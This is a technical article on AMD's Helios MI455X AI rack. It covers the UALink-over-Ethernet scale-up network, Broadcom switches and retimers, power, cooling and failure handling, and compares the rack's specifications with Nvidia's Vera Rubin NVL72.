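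Helios puts switches between the GPUs instead. Two GPUs can now exchange data at their full 3.6 terabytes a second, more than 23 times what a pair had before. AMD says it also sends all the traffic through switches because every route then has the same speed and delay, which makes work easier to schedule, and the same protection against errors.

### One transfer, from request to memory

Suppose GPU A has to copy 36 megabytes of cached data to GPU B in another part of the rack. AMD's white paper and ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report of AMD's talk at a chip design conference, describe the main steps:

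1. Before any data moves, the software on B exports a region of its memory, and the software on A maps that region into its own address space.
2. A's software asks a direct memory access (DMA) engine to make the copy. A DMA engine moves data on its own, so the GPU's processors can go on calculating.
3. The MI455X splits this engine into two parts. A front-end unit cuts the request into pieces and distributes them among back-end units, which sit next to the outgoing links. If all 36 links are free, each carries one megabyte.
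4. The UALoE interface at each link packs the data into Ethernet packets. It can also encrypt them.
5. The packets travel over copper cables at the back of the rack. Each lane needs one pair of wires for each direction, which Shan and colleagues add up to 10,368 pairs for the rack.
6. Every packet passes through exactly one switch, which forwards it to B.
7. B's interface receives the packets, and the data goes into B's HBM. If a packet is lost, the hardware replays it on the affected link or sends it again from A.

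At the peak rate, the copy takes 20 microseconds plus the route's fixed delay. Over a single link of the old mesh, it would take about 470 microseconds.

The split engine simplifies communication libraries, the software that moves data between GPUs for AI frameworks. They don't need a map of the links because the front-end units choose which links to use. For small accesses, a program can skip the DMA engine because any of the GPU's 256 processors can read or write a remote address directly.

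### What is UALink and what is Ethernet

Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink) is an open standard for connecting accelerators. A consortium that includes AMD, Intel, Cisco and Meta released version 1.0 in 2025 as an alternative to Nvidia's NVLink, according to Converge Digest. The standard covers both the memory operations and the format in which links and switches carry them, so a native UALink network needs switch chips made for UALink.

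Helios has no such chips in its scale-up network. The lanes and switches are Ethernet, and the white paper says the GPUs use the Infinity Fabric protocol over them. After AMD previewed the system in 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that AMD had renamed its "Infinity Fabric over Ethernet" to UALink over Ethernet, and that the racks were not using real UALink. This seems right. The older name was still in use at the Hot Chips talk in August 2026, where ServeTheHome lists the GPU's connections as "IFoE links". Infinity Fabric and UALink are related, though, since AMD contributed much of its own technology to the UALink consortium.

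Native UALink does have a job in Helios, but a different one. It connects each GPU to the network cards that lead out of the rack, over lanes of 128 gigabits a second. (The white paper's conclusion confuses matters further by swapping the terms "scale-up" and "scale-out".)

AMD's claim of openness is therefore stronger for the switches than for the GPUs. UALoE follows ESUN, an open industry effort to adapt Ethernet to scale-up networks, and any company could in principle make a suitable switch. But another company's accelerator would have to implement AMD's protocol before it could share memory with an MI455X.

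### The bandwidth and the 12 switches

Each lane carries 200 gigabits a second in each direction, and two lanes make a link. The advertised figures follow from this:

36 links × 2 lanes × 200 gigabits = 14.4 terabits a second, or 1.8 terabytes a second, one way

1.8 terabytes × 2 directions = 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU

3.6 terabytes × 72 GPUs = 259 terabytes a second per rack, which AMD rounds to 260

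The 260 terabytes a second in AMD's brochures is thus a bidirectional figure, and the one-way total is 130. AMD's material variously counts the connections as 72 lanes, 36 links or 18 "stations" of 800 gigabits a second, all of which add up to the same 14.4 terabits a second.

These are peak specifications. The lanes signal at about 212 gigabits a second, and the excess over 200 is used mostly for error correction. Packet headers use part of the 200, leaving less for data.

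The switches are Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, an Ethernet chip with 512 lanes of 200 gigabits a second. The GPUs have 72 × 72 = 5,184 lanes between them. Ten switches have 5,120, which is just too few. Eleven have enough, but a GPU's 72 lanes don't divide evenly by 11. With 12 switches, each GPU sends six lanes to every switch:

72 GPUs × 6 lanes = 432 lanes per switch

The other 80 lanes of each switch, or 16%, are idle. Shan and colleagues attribute this to AMD's use of a merchant chip, which Broadcom sells to any buyer. Nvidia designed its own switch chip, NVSwitch, for a 72-GPU rack. It handles 28.8 terabits a second, exactly 400 gigabits for each GPU. AMD's idle lanes don't slow the GPUs down, but customers pay for switch capacity they can't use inside the rack.

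A switch with a capacity of 115.2 terabits a second would fit Helios better. It would have 576 lanes, or eight for each GPU, so nine switches could replace the 12. Marvell, a chip company that competes with Broadcom, was planning a UALink switch of this size.

### What happened to the native UALink switches

SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that AMD chose Tomahawk 6 because UALink switches from Marvell and Astera Labs would not be ready by late 2026. Native UALink still looked possible at the time of CES in January 2026, when Tom's Hardware wrote that Helios would use it if suppliers such as Astera Labs and XConn delivered switches in the second half of the year, and would otherwise fall back on Ethernet.

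Marvell seemed committed to the technology. It agreed to buy XConn that month, and its chief executive, Matt Murphy, said the deal would "expand our UALink scale-up switch team", according to insideHPC's *Marvell to Acquire XConn for AI Data Center Connectivity* (2026). Converge Digest reported that Marvell expected its large UALink switch in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Astera Labs' chief executive, Jitendra Mohan, told investors the company would be ready for customers' first systems in 2027.

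Shilov (2026) reports in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* that by June 2026 AMD had adopted the fallback, UALink over Ethernet (UALoE), for the first Helios systems. Marvell had canceled its native UALink switches by early December and plans to concentrate on UALoE and other Ethernet products, according to Shilov (2026) in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*. "Ethernet always wins," Marvell's chief executive said on an earnings call.

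Marvell had bought into XConn's team, so its withdrawal probably removes two of the possible suppliers. Astera Labs' 2027 target is still the clearest prospect for a native switch, but Mohan gave that date before Marvell withdrew. A Helios rack with native UALink now looks unlikely in the near future.

Marvell's reversal is weak evidence about which technology is faster. Earlier in 2026, Dave Lazovsky, who runs its data-center networking business, called UALink's memory-based design inherently more efficient than sending Ethernet packets (张, 2026, *AI基础设施撞上“墙”！*). Marvell was planning to sell UALink switches at the time, so he had a reason to praise the design. But Marvell could also have dropped an efficient design because too few customers wanted it.

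### Dependence on Broadcom

AMD makes the GPUs, CPUs and network cards in Helios, but Broadcom makes the switch chip that connects the GPUs. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD had no real choice, because Broadcom was the only merchant supplier shipping a switch of about 100 terabits a second with 200-gigabit lanes. They point out that this ties AMD's schedule to Broadcom's. When a link fails, engineers from separate companies also have to work together to find the cause.

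There is more choice in who builds the switch around the chip. HPE's Juniper unit developed a Helios switch with Broadcom, according to Lockwood.

Marvell's turn to Ethernet could eventually give AMD a second switch chip supplier. Marvell has an Ethernet switch chip in the same class, the Teralynx T100 (Morgan, 2026, *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100*). In June, Marvell was still developing it and named signaling circuits and packaging as the main hurdles for such chips (Liu, 2026, *Marvell says SerDes and packaging are key hurdles in switch chip development*). AMD would also have to test the chip with UALoE, so it won't help supply the first racks.

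### Weak signals and 550 retimers

At 200 gigabits a second, an electrical signal fades and blurs noticeably over even a meter or two of copper. A circuit called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) sends and receives the signal. If the SerDes cannot compensate for the losses, engineers add retimers, chips that recover the bits from the weakened signal and send them on as a fresh one.

Shan and colleagues report that Helios needs many retimers, even though AMD kept the cables short by placing the six switch trays in the middle of the rack, with nine compute trays above and nine below. Nvidia's comparable rack has a passive backplane (the cables and connectors at the back) with no retimers. Shan and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the difference. AMD may have compromised signal quality by designing lanes that can switch between several protocols and speeds, or its SerDes may simply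 be worse than Nvidia's.

The summary of their article says that "up to 85%" of the Helios backplane needs retiming, which takes over 550 Broadcom retimers per rack. The main text says that about 85% of the links will have retimers in Meta's version, which uses a cut-down GPU and smaller switches. It gives no separate percentage for the standard rack.

The number 550 probably describes a standard rack, which has 5,184 lanes. 85% of those is about 4,406, which would take 551 retimers if each handles eight lanes, a common size. Meta's version has six switches of 51.2 terabits a second, less than a third of the capacity used in the standard rack, so the same percentage would require far fewer retimers. The 85% is best read as an expected figure for Meta and an upper limit for everyone else. AMD has not published a count, and the article's evidence comes from supply-chain checks and engineering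 analysis, which outsiders cannot easily verify.

Retimers add cost, power use and a little delay to each link, though they don't lower its rated bandwidth. Technicians also have to tune them when bringing up a rack, which contributes to the production problems described later. Retimers also increase dependence on Broadcom, which supplies both them and the switches.

### AMD's case for Ethernet

AMD's *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026) focuses on reliability. Every GPU connects to all 12 switches, so if one switch fails, each GPU loses a twelfth of its bandwidth but can still reach every other GPU. If a tray with two switches fails, each GPU still has 3.0 of its 3.6 terabytes per second. AMD says the system automatically moves traffic to the remaining paths and the workload keeps running.

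ServeTheHome reports that the DMA engines spread their transfers over the five remaining trays, while software has to redirect the memory accesses that processors make directly. The network management program runs as three copies on the switches. It survives the loss of one copy, and after a second loss operators can still read the network's state but not change it.

A failed compute tray is more serious because the data in its GPUs' memory is lost. Operators can divide a rack into virtual pods, isolated groups of GPUs, so that such a failure affects only one group, but the job in that group may have to restart from its last saved state. All this describes AMD's design, and AMD has given no results from tests in which engineers pulled out switches under load. Any network that connects each GPU to every switch, including Nvidia's, has the same basic redundancy.

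AMD's other argument is that Ethernet is familiar. Cloud companies already have staff and monitoring tools for it, which Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* describes as an advantage over a vendor's own link. The article cites figures from the research firm Dell'Oro showing that Ethernet made up roughly two-thirds of switch sales for AI clusters in the first three months of 2026. In 2025, Ethernet overtook InfiniBand, the main alternative, in the networks that join AI servers. But those networks mostly pass messages between machines, so Ethernet's success there doesn't show that it suits memory reads and writes inside a rack, which are smaller and more sensitive to delay.

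### Ethernet against NVLink

Nvidia's NVLink does the same job in much the same way. The GPUs read and write each other's memory, a copper backplane connects them to switches, and each route between two GPUs passes through one switch. Nvidia rates NVLink on its Rubin GPU at 3.6 terabytes a second, the same as AMD's figure. The main differences are the data format and who controls the parts.

| | UALoE in Helios | Native UALink | NVLink in Vera Rubin |
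|---|---|---|---|
| Memory protocol | AMD's Infinity Fabric | UALink | NVLink |
| Format on the wire | Ethernet packets | UALink's own | NVLink's own |
| Switch chip | Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | Marvell's canceled; Astera Labs aimed for 2027 | Nvidia NVSwitch |
| Switch capacity idle with 72 GPUs | 16% | None with a 115.2-terabit chip | None |
| Backplane | Up to 85% of links retimed | No Helios version exists | Passive |

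Nvidia can tune the GPU, the link and the switch together. NVSwitch can also do some arithmetic, such as adding values from several GPUs as they pass through, which reduces traffic when GPUs combine results. AMD's white paper describes no equivalent in Helios.

The usual objection to Ethernet is that its packets carry too much overhead for memory traffic. A standard Ethernet packet needs 38 bytes for its header, error check and spacing. If a GPU sent each 128-byte piece of data in its own packet, only 77% of the link's capacity would carry data. Putting sixteen pieces in one packet would raise this to 98%, but the first piece would have to wait for the others. At 400 gigabits a second, a packet with 2,048 bytes of data takes at least 41 nanoseconds to fill, and much longer if requests arrive slowly. UALoE adjusts how much data it packs together as it runs, to trade bandwidth against delay.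 AMD says the interface is much more compact than a normal Ethernet network card because it handles only memory transfers over short links.

How well this works is still unknown. AMD calls the network "low-latency" in its white paper but gives no latency figure, and ServeTheHome's report of the Hot Chips talk doesn't include one. No outside laboratory appears to have published a measurement. A useful test would time a small read from another GPU's memory on both Helios and Vera Rubin, first with the network idle and then under heavy load.

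The delay in each exchange between GPUs matters more when each GPU is working on fewer answers at once. Kimi K2 Thinking, the model in AMD's comparison with Nvidia, has 60 layers with experts. Each layer needs two exchanges between GPUs, one to send data to the experts and one to return the results, so each new token involves 120 exchanges in sequence. With 200 answers in progress on each GPU, eight experts per token and 8-bit data, a GPU sends about 11 megabytes per exchange, which takes 6.4 microseconds at the peak rate. Bandwidth then matters more than a delay of a microsecond or less. With only ten answers per GPU, sending the data takes 0.3 microseconds, and the delay could easily make up most of the exchange time.

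If UALoE were one microsecond slower than NVLink on each exchange, and the software could not do other work during the wait, each token would take 0.12 milliseconds longer. That is about 1% of the time per token for a user who receives 100 tokens a second, and 12% for one who receives 1,000. A slower network would therefore hurt Helios most in the fast, lightly loaded services where AMD claims its largest gains over the MI355X.

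## What is inside a Helios rack

The Helios cabinet is 1.2 meters wide, twice the width of earlier racks of its type, and 1.3 meters deep. It follows Open Rack Wide (ORW), a standard that Meta introduced in October 2025 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs for data centers. According to AMD, Helios is the first system to use the standard.

The cabinet has room for 44 units of equipment, each 48 millimeters high. From top to bottom, the white paper from AMD shows:

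- a management switch and power equipment
- nine compute trays, each with four GPUs and a CPU
- six switch trays, which connect the GPUs
- nine more compute trays
- more power equipment

Each tray is one unit high and as wide as the cabinet allows. Four cartridges of copper cable at the back carry the scale-up network. A vertical metal bar called the busbar supplies electricity, and pipes supply coolant. A tray connects to all three as it slides in, so technicians don't have to plug in cables.

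Sliding a compute tray into the rack takes 265 pounds of force, and a switch tray takes 690, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*. Most of the difference probably comes from the cable contacts, since a compute tray has 288 scale-up lanes and a switch tray has 864.

AMD's white paper and brochures don't give the rack's weight. ServeTheHome puts a compute tray at 170 pounds (77 kilograms), so the 18 compute trays weigh nearly 1.4 metric tons, which is about 890 kilograms per square meter of cabinet floor. The full rack is heavier because these figures exclude the switch trays, power equipment, cables, coolant and the cabinet itself.

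AMD said in 2025 that the double-wide layout reduces weight density by spreading the equipment over more floor. The drawback is that each rack takes up more space. ABI Research's *Helios Moves from Architecture to Product at Advancing AI 2026* (2026) describes the format as nearly twice the size of Nvidia's NVL72 and says operators must work out the floor loading before installing any racks.

### Power and cooling

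The best source for the rack's power draw is Schneider Electric's *10.4 MW Greenfield / 6.2 MW Retrofit* (2026), a design for Helios data centers that allows up to 246 kilowatts per rack. ServeTheHome, citing AMD, says the cooling system must remove 245 kilowatts of heat. The two figures agree because a computer turns practically all its electricity into heat. They aren't independent, since AMD and Schneider developed the design together. Both are design maximums, not measurements of a running rack.

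The GPUs use most of the power. AMD rates the MI455X at a maximum of 2,500 watts in a July brochure, so the rack's 72 GPUs can draw 180 kilowatts. At maximum power and peak speed, the chip does about 2.2 times as much FP4 arithmetic per watt as the MI355X, but only about 12% more 16-bit arithmetic per watt.

Each switch tray uses roughly 7 kilowatts, according to ServeTheHome, so all six use about 42. This leaves 24 kilowatts for everything else, including 18 CPUs, their memory and well over a hundred network cards. That is little power for so many parts, so the 246-kilowatt figure is probably lower than what the rack would draw if every part reached its maximum at once.

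Delivering 246 kilowatts at 50 volts takes a current of nearly 5,000 amperes. A current that large heats even a thick metal bar, so the busbar is liquid-cooled too.

The rack needs 385 liters of coolant a minute. If the coolant were plain water and absorbed all 245 kilowatts, it would warm by about 9°C on its way through.

Liquid cooling does not capture all of a Helios rack's heat. AMD says it captures roughly 89%, while the joint announcement with Schneider, in Mining Weekly's *Schneider Electric and AMD Release First Helios Platform Reference Design* (2026), gives a figure of up to 84%. Neither source explains the difference. These figures imply that between 27 and 39 kilowatts would escape into the room's air. Fierce Network's *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* (2026) puts a Helios rack at about 20 times the power of a conventional one, which implies about 12 kilowatts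 for the conventional rack. The room's air conditioning would therefore have to remove as much heat from one Helios rack as from two or three conventional racks. For existing buildings, Schneider offers rear doors with built-in heat exchangers, which cool the air as it leaves the rack.

Schneider expects a power usage effectiveness (PUE) as low as 1.12 at full load, which ABI Research describes as a modeled figure. PUE is a facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, so at 1.12 each 246-kilowatt rack would need about 30 kilowatts more for cooling and electrical losses. The design covers up to 10.4 megawatts of computing equipment in a new building, enough for at most 42 full racks, or up to 6.2 megawatts in an existing building, enough for 25.

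### One compute tray

A compute tray works as a server with four GPUs. According to AMD's white paper, it contains:

- four MI455X GPUs with 1.7 terabytes of HBM4 between them
- one 96-core Epyc 9G76, a Venice processor
- 1 terabyte of ordinary memory, in sixteen 64-gigabyte modules
- five slots for solid-state drives (SSDs)
- eight or twelve Pensando Vulcano cards, which connect the GPUs to other racks
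- one Pensando Salina card, which carries users' requests and the answers
- a management module with its own network connection

A direct link between the CPU and each GPU carries 128 gigabytes a second each way. The CPU can read GPU memory over this link, and the hardware keeps data consistent between the two processors. Software can use the CPU's memory as overflow space for key-value caches, but the GPU reads it much more slowly than its own HBM. Moving 10 gigabytes over the link takes at least 78 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 milliseconds to read the same amount from HBM.

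Sources describe the rack's CPU core count differently. *Helios*, a forum post from before the launch, gives 4,608 cores per rack, or 18 processors with 256 cores each. AMD's technical blog lists 18 processors "each with up to 256 cores", which would make 4,608 the maximum.

The standard rack has 96 cores per processor, or 1,728 in total. The white paper names the exact model, and ServeTheHome reports the same number from the launch and from AMD's Hot Chips talk in August. According to Converge Digest's *AMD Puts Helios Into Production as AI Reshapes Data Centers* (2026), AMD presented a fast 96-core chip for servers that host GPUs and a 256-core chip for running the isolated workspaces of many AI agents, which explains the other number. The blog also lists up to 36 terabytes of ordinary memory per rack, twice what the white paper's trays hold, so its figures seem to be upper limits rather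 than the standard configuration.

### Vulcano and the network between racks

A job that needs more than 72 GPUs has to send data between racks. Each Vulcano is an 800-gigabit Ethernet card that uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which writes data straight into another machine's memory without involving its CPU.

RoCEv2, the older standard for RDMA over Ethernet, normally sends all of a connection's packets along one path so that they arrive in order. If two busy connections share a path, both slow down, even when other paths are free. Operators can reduce the problem by splitting a transfer among many connections, but the network cards then have more connections to manage.

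Vulcano can instead spread the packets of a single connection over many paths, which is called packet spraying. Some paths are faster than others, so packets arrive out of order. The receiving card has to place each one correctly in memory and track which are missing.

Suppose a GPU sends 64 kilobytes as 16 packets, and the third gets lost. Many RoCEv2 cards would resend all 14 packets from the third onward. With selective acknowledgment, the receiver reports which packets have arrived, so the sender resends only the missing one. Selective acknowledgment matters more with spraying, because a card that treated every late packet as lost would constantly resend data.

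Spraying relieves crowded paths in the middle of the network. It doesn't help when many GPUs send to the same GPU at once, because all the paths end at the same few cards. Congestion control then has to slow the senders down. In the established method, DCQCN, switches mark packets when their queues grow, and the receiver signals the sender to reduce its speed. Vulcano supports DCQCN and newer methods, including those of the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that adapts Ethernet for AI clusters. Its processing engines are programmable, so new congestion rules don't necessarily require new cards.

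At Hot Chips, AMD compared RoCEv2 with MRC, a newer protocol that uses packet spraying and selective acknowledgment. The test was an all-reduce, in which GPUs combine their results and each receives the total. ServeTheHome reports that MRC had higher throughput with one connection, while RoCEv2 needed more and more connections. The comparison is AMD's own, and MRC's advantage may differ on a large cluster with other traffic.

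### Two or three cards per GPU

AMD's headline scale-out figure assumes three cards for every GPU:

3 cards × 800 gigabits = 2.4 terabits a second, or 300 gigabytes a second, one way

300 gigabytes × 2 directions × 72 GPUs = 43.2 terabytes a second

AMD confirms in a solution brief that its figure of 43 terabytes a second counts both directions. With two cards per GPU, the total falls to 28.8 terabytes a second, and the rack needs 144 cards instead of 216.

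Customers can choose two or three cards per GPU, according to ServeTheHome. Two may well be the usual choice, since the board that ServeTheHome photographed at the launch had four of its six positions filled, or two cards per GPU. However, a display board is weak evidence of what customers order.

Some customers may be limited to two network cards per GPU. The GPU can connect to three cards only through UALink, while ordinary PCIe connections support two. ServeTheHome saw a version of the tray with standard OCP slots, which would suit customers who prefer Broadcom's network cards. Such cards normally use PCIe, so customers who choose them probably can't connect a third card to each GPU.

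In its launch announcement for Helios, AMD (2026) advertises 50% more scale-out bandwidth than Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, but this advantage depends on having a third network card per GPU. The claim implies that Nvidia's rack has 28.8 terabytes a second, the same as Helios with two cards per GPU.

The value of the third card depends on how much data leaves the rack. Sending 30 gigabytes of cached data from a GPU to one in another rack takes at least 100 milliseconds with three cards and 150 with two. A model that fits in one rack and runs both prefill and decode there would benefit much less from the third card.

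### When something fails

With 24 trays and thousands of high-speed connections, some part of the rack will eventually fail. The effect depends on which part it is:

| What fails | What the rack loses | What happens to running jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One scale-up link | About 3% of one GPU's scale-up bandwidth | They continue over other links |
| One switch | About 8% of every GPU's scale-up bandwidth | They continue through the other 11 switches |
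| One switch tray | About 17% of every GPU's scale-up bandwidth | They continue through the other five trays |
| One compute tray | Four GPUs and the data in their memory | Jobs that use the tray restart from a saved state |

The percentages are shares of the network, such as one link in 36, and the slowdown could be smaller or larger. A job that rarely uses its full bandwidth may barely slow down, but when all 72 GPUs have to wait for one another, a single GPU with a lost link can delay the rest.

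During recovery, AMD says, its management software needs about a second to redirect the memory accesses that processors make themselves. If a chatbot service stopped for that second, a user who normally receives 100 tokens a second would fall 100 tokens behind. ServeTheHome reports that AMD considers a short pause better than reloading a job from its last checkpoint (saved state), which can lose much more of a training job's work.

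Technicians can replace a tray without draining the coolant while the other 23 trays keep running. Operators can choose how many spare power supplies to include, from one extra unit to a complete duplicate set. If the building loses power, capacitors keep the rack running just long enough for an orderly shutdown. Sensors report the location of any coolant leaks.

### Sharing a rack among tenants

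A cloud company can rent a rack's virtual pods, or vPods, to different customers. Each vPod consists of whole compute trays and has between four and 72 GPUs. A vPod's trays don't have to be adjacent because every GPU is equally far from every other through the switches.

The size of the vPods determines how much work a failed compute tray interrupts. If each tray failed once every three years on average, a rack with 18 trays would have a failure about every two months. Each failure would interrupt all 72 GPUs if one job used the whole rack, but only eight if the rack were divided into nine vPods of eight GPUs. But a model in a small vPod has less memory and can't spread its experts as widely. An operator could also run a job on 64 GPUs and keep two trays as spares, since any healthy tray can join a vPod.

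Operators can also split a single GPU into two, four or eight parts. The smallest part has one of the eight compute dies and 54 gigabytes of memory, so a full rack could in principle provide 576 of them. Splitting suits small models, but changing how a GPU's memory is divided requires a reboot.

Customers who share hardware need protection from one another and, in some cases, from the cloud company. The GPUs can encrypt traffic on the scale-up network, and according to AMD's white paper, a customer's virtual machine doesn't need to trust the host's operating system. However, according to a footnote in the Hot Chips talk, reported by ServeTheHome, a malicious hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) can undermine some integrity guarantees on the current MI455X, although data and models stay confidential. A hostile operator might therefore be able to tamper with some of a customer's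 data or computation.

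## How Helios compares with Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in one liquid-cooled rack. *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Burke, 2026) describes this as the first generation in which AMD matches the specifications of Nvidia's flagship rack.

The comparison has shifted in AMD's favor since the launch. By late October 2026, Nvidia had lowered each Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second and its NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3.0, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026). Nvidia also raised the scale-out bandwidth from 0.4 to 0.45. AMD made its July claims against the older figures, but the table uses the current ones from Nvidia's product page. All speeds are peak specifications.

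| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Helios relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic, dense | 2,900 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops | 15% more |
| FP4 arithmetic, Nvidia's sparse rating | – | 3,600 petaflops | – |
| FP8 arithmetic, dense | 1,450 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops | 15% more |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic | 362 petaflops | 288 petaflops | 26% more |
| HBM4 capacity | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | 50% more |
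| HBM4 bandwidth | 1,680 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | About 20% more |
| Scale-up bandwidth, bidirectional | 259 TB/s | 216 TB/s | 20% more |
| Scale-out bandwidth, bidirectional, three cards per GPU in Helios | 43.2 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | 33% more |
| The same with two cards per GPU in Helios | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | 11% less |
| CPUs | 18, with 1,728 cores | 36, with 3,168 cores | 45% fewer cores |
| CPU memory | 18 TB | Up to 54 TB | 67% less |
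| Power | Up to 246 kW | About 180 kW, implied | Not comparable |

### The 15% lead in computing speed

Nvidia rates Rubin's FP4 performance at 35 petaflops for training, which it labels dense, and 50 for inference, which it labels sparse. AMD's claim uses the training figure. The MI455X's 40.3 petaflops are 15% more than 35, but about 19% less than 50.

A dense rating counts only the multiplications the chip performs, while a sparse rating assumes it can skip some. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) explains how Rubin does this. The hardware takes activations (the values a model computes as it runs) in groups of four, keeps two from each group and treats the others as zero. The matrix units can then work twice as fast. Nvidia has offered a similar feature for weights since 2020, but developers had to prune and retrain their models to use it, and according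 to Ibarra and colleagues, nobody did. The new version needs no retraining.

It does discard information, though. In attention, Rubin can drop half the scores before the softmax step, and Ibarra and colleagues point out that Nvidia had published no data on how this affects accuracy. For now, the dense figure is therefore the fairer basis for comparison, and AMD's 15% is correct by that measure.

The headline of Amir (2026), *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute*, includes the qualifier that AMD wins on compute "only if you count it at the GPU level". This is misleading because AMD leads on dense arithmetic and trails Nvidia's sparse rating whether one counts GPUs or racks. Nvidia's figure of 3,600 petaflops per rack is 72 times its per-GPU sparse rating, while 72 times the dense rating is 2,520 petaflops.

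A better objection is that AMD quotes peak performance for MXFP4, while Nvidia quotes it for the more precise NVFP4. If the MI455X ran NVFP4 13% slower than MXFP4, AMD's lead would disappear.

Shan and colleagues call the advantage mild given how much more silicon AMD puts in each package. It should matter more for training and prefill than for decode.

### Memory: more capacity than the rack can always use

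Nvidia originally wanted its memory to run far above the standard HBM4 speed, to make up for having eight stacks per GPU to AMD's 12. SemiAnalysis forecast that suppliers would struggle and that the first Rubin GPUs would reach only about 20 terabytes a second. In July, Shan and colleagues wrote that the suppliers had solved the problem. The final figure, 19.2 terabytes a second, is below even SemiAnalysis's forecast. Amir's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that Nvidia "quietly edited" its specification sheet. Nvidia has since commented officially on the change, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026).

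In July, AMD advertised 6% more memory bandwidth than Nvidia. Per GPU, AMD now leads by 21% in bandwidth and still leads by 50% in memory capacity, with 432 gigabytes to Nvidia's 288.

The faster the service has to be, the less of that capacity it can use. An MI455X needs 18.5 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, and a Rubin GPU needs 15. If the memory were full of active conversations and the GPU read all of it for every token, each user could get at most 54 tokens a second on Helios and 67 on Vera Rubin. Techniques that produce several tokens per pass raise both limits. At 100 tokens a second, neither GPU can read its whole memory for every token. Bandwidth then limits the number of active users, so AMD's advantage is closer to its 21% lead in bandwidth than to its 50% lead in capacity.

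Extra capacity is still useful for conversations that are waiting, for example while an agent runs a program. If the rack discards a waiting conversation's key-value cache, it has to process the whole prompt again. SemiAnalysis recorded about three months of its own staff's work with coding agents, and the median request had 140,000 tokens of input. Shan and colleagues estimate that 8,192 tokens use roughly 290 megabytes of cache in DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights. At that rate, one median request needs 5 gigabytes. After loading one copy of the model in FP4, Helios would have room in HBM for about 6,200 caches of that size, and Vera Rubin for about 4,100.

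But waiting caches can also sit in the CPUs' memory, and Nvidia has much more of it. Its 54 terabytes could hold another 10,900 caches, while the 18 terabytes in a standard Helios rack could hold 3,600. Nvidia also has the faster link between CPU and GPU, which it rates at 1.8 terabytes a second for each pair of GPUs. If that counts both directions, a GPU could fetch a 5-gigabyte cache in about 11 milliseconds, compared with 39 on Helios. AMD's memory advantage could therefore become a disadvantage for long conversations with many pauses.

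AMD had planned to avoid this. According to Shan and colleagues, earlier designs attached up to a terabyte of ordinary memory directly to each MI455X, which would have added up to 72 terabytes per rack. They believe AMD dropped this feature because memory was scarce.

Rubin's 3-bit weight format could also offset AMD's lead in bandwidth. Including its lookup tables, the format takes 3.125 bits per weight, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4. At 19.2 terabytes a second, Rubin would read weights as fast as a chip reading MXFP4 at 26 terabytes a second, which is more bandwidth than the MI455X has. The benefit doesn't extend to the key-value cache, and it depends on models staying accurate. Ibarra and colleagues note that 512 weights share one lookup table, while NVFP4 adjusts its scale for every 16 weights.

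### Links inside and outside the rack

When AMD launched Helios in July 2026, both companies rated their scale-up links at 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU. Nvidia has since cut its figure to 3.0, which gives AMD a 20% lead.

This helps most when each GPU is working on many answers at once. In the earlier example of Kimi K2 Thinking with 200 answers per GPU, each exchange between GPUs took 6.4 microseconds at AMD's peak rate and would take 7.7 at Nvidia's new rate. AMD's Ethernet-based network could therefore add 1.3 microseconds more delay than NVLink and still finish each exchange in the same time. With ten answers per GPU, that margin shrinks to less than a tenth of a microsecond.

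In a July blog post, Nvidia claimed that its sixth-generation NVLink has a third of the latency of "off-the-shelf Ethernet" and ten times its packet rate. Helios uses an off-the-shelf switch chip, but AMD designed the interface in the GPU for memory traffic, so Nvidia's ratios may not apply to Helios. Nvidia has also worked to reduce NVLink's latency. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Rubin needs fewer back-and-forth messages per transfer than Blackwell, whose NVLink latency was several times that of Google's and Amazon's AI chips.

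AMD's claim that Helios has 50% more scale-out bandwidth than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack is out of date. With three network cards per GPU, Helios now has 33% more. With two, which Shan and colleagues expect most customers to choose, it has 11% less.

### Power per rack and per site

Nvidia's specification table has no power figure for the rack, but it lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, which comes to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 180 kilowatts per rack. That is a site-wide average in a configuration Nvidia calls MaxLPS, whereas AMD's 246 kilowatts is a design maximum for a single rack.

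With Schneider's best-case overhead of 12%, a 100-megawatt site could power about 363 Helios racks at their maximum, or 26,000 GPUs. Those GPUs would have a combined FP4 peak of about 1.05 zettaflops (1 zettaflop is 1,000 exaflops), while Nvidia lists 1.4 zettaflops for its 40,000 GPUs. On these numbers, Helios has 15% more computing speed per rack but 25% less per site, so the faster rack may not give the faster data center when the electricity supply is fixed. The per-site gap would narrow if operators ran Helios below its maximum, as they probably would.

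### What "30% more tokens per dollar" requires

Tokens per dollar is throughput divided by price. AMD published neither its modeled throughput nor its projected price, and different combinations of the two give the same 30%:

| Helios throughput relative to Vera Rubin | Hourly price needed for 30% more tokens per dollar |
|---|---|
| 10% lower | 31% lower |
| Equal | 23% lower |
| 15% higher | 12% lower |
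| 21% higher | 7% lower |
| 30% higher | Equal |

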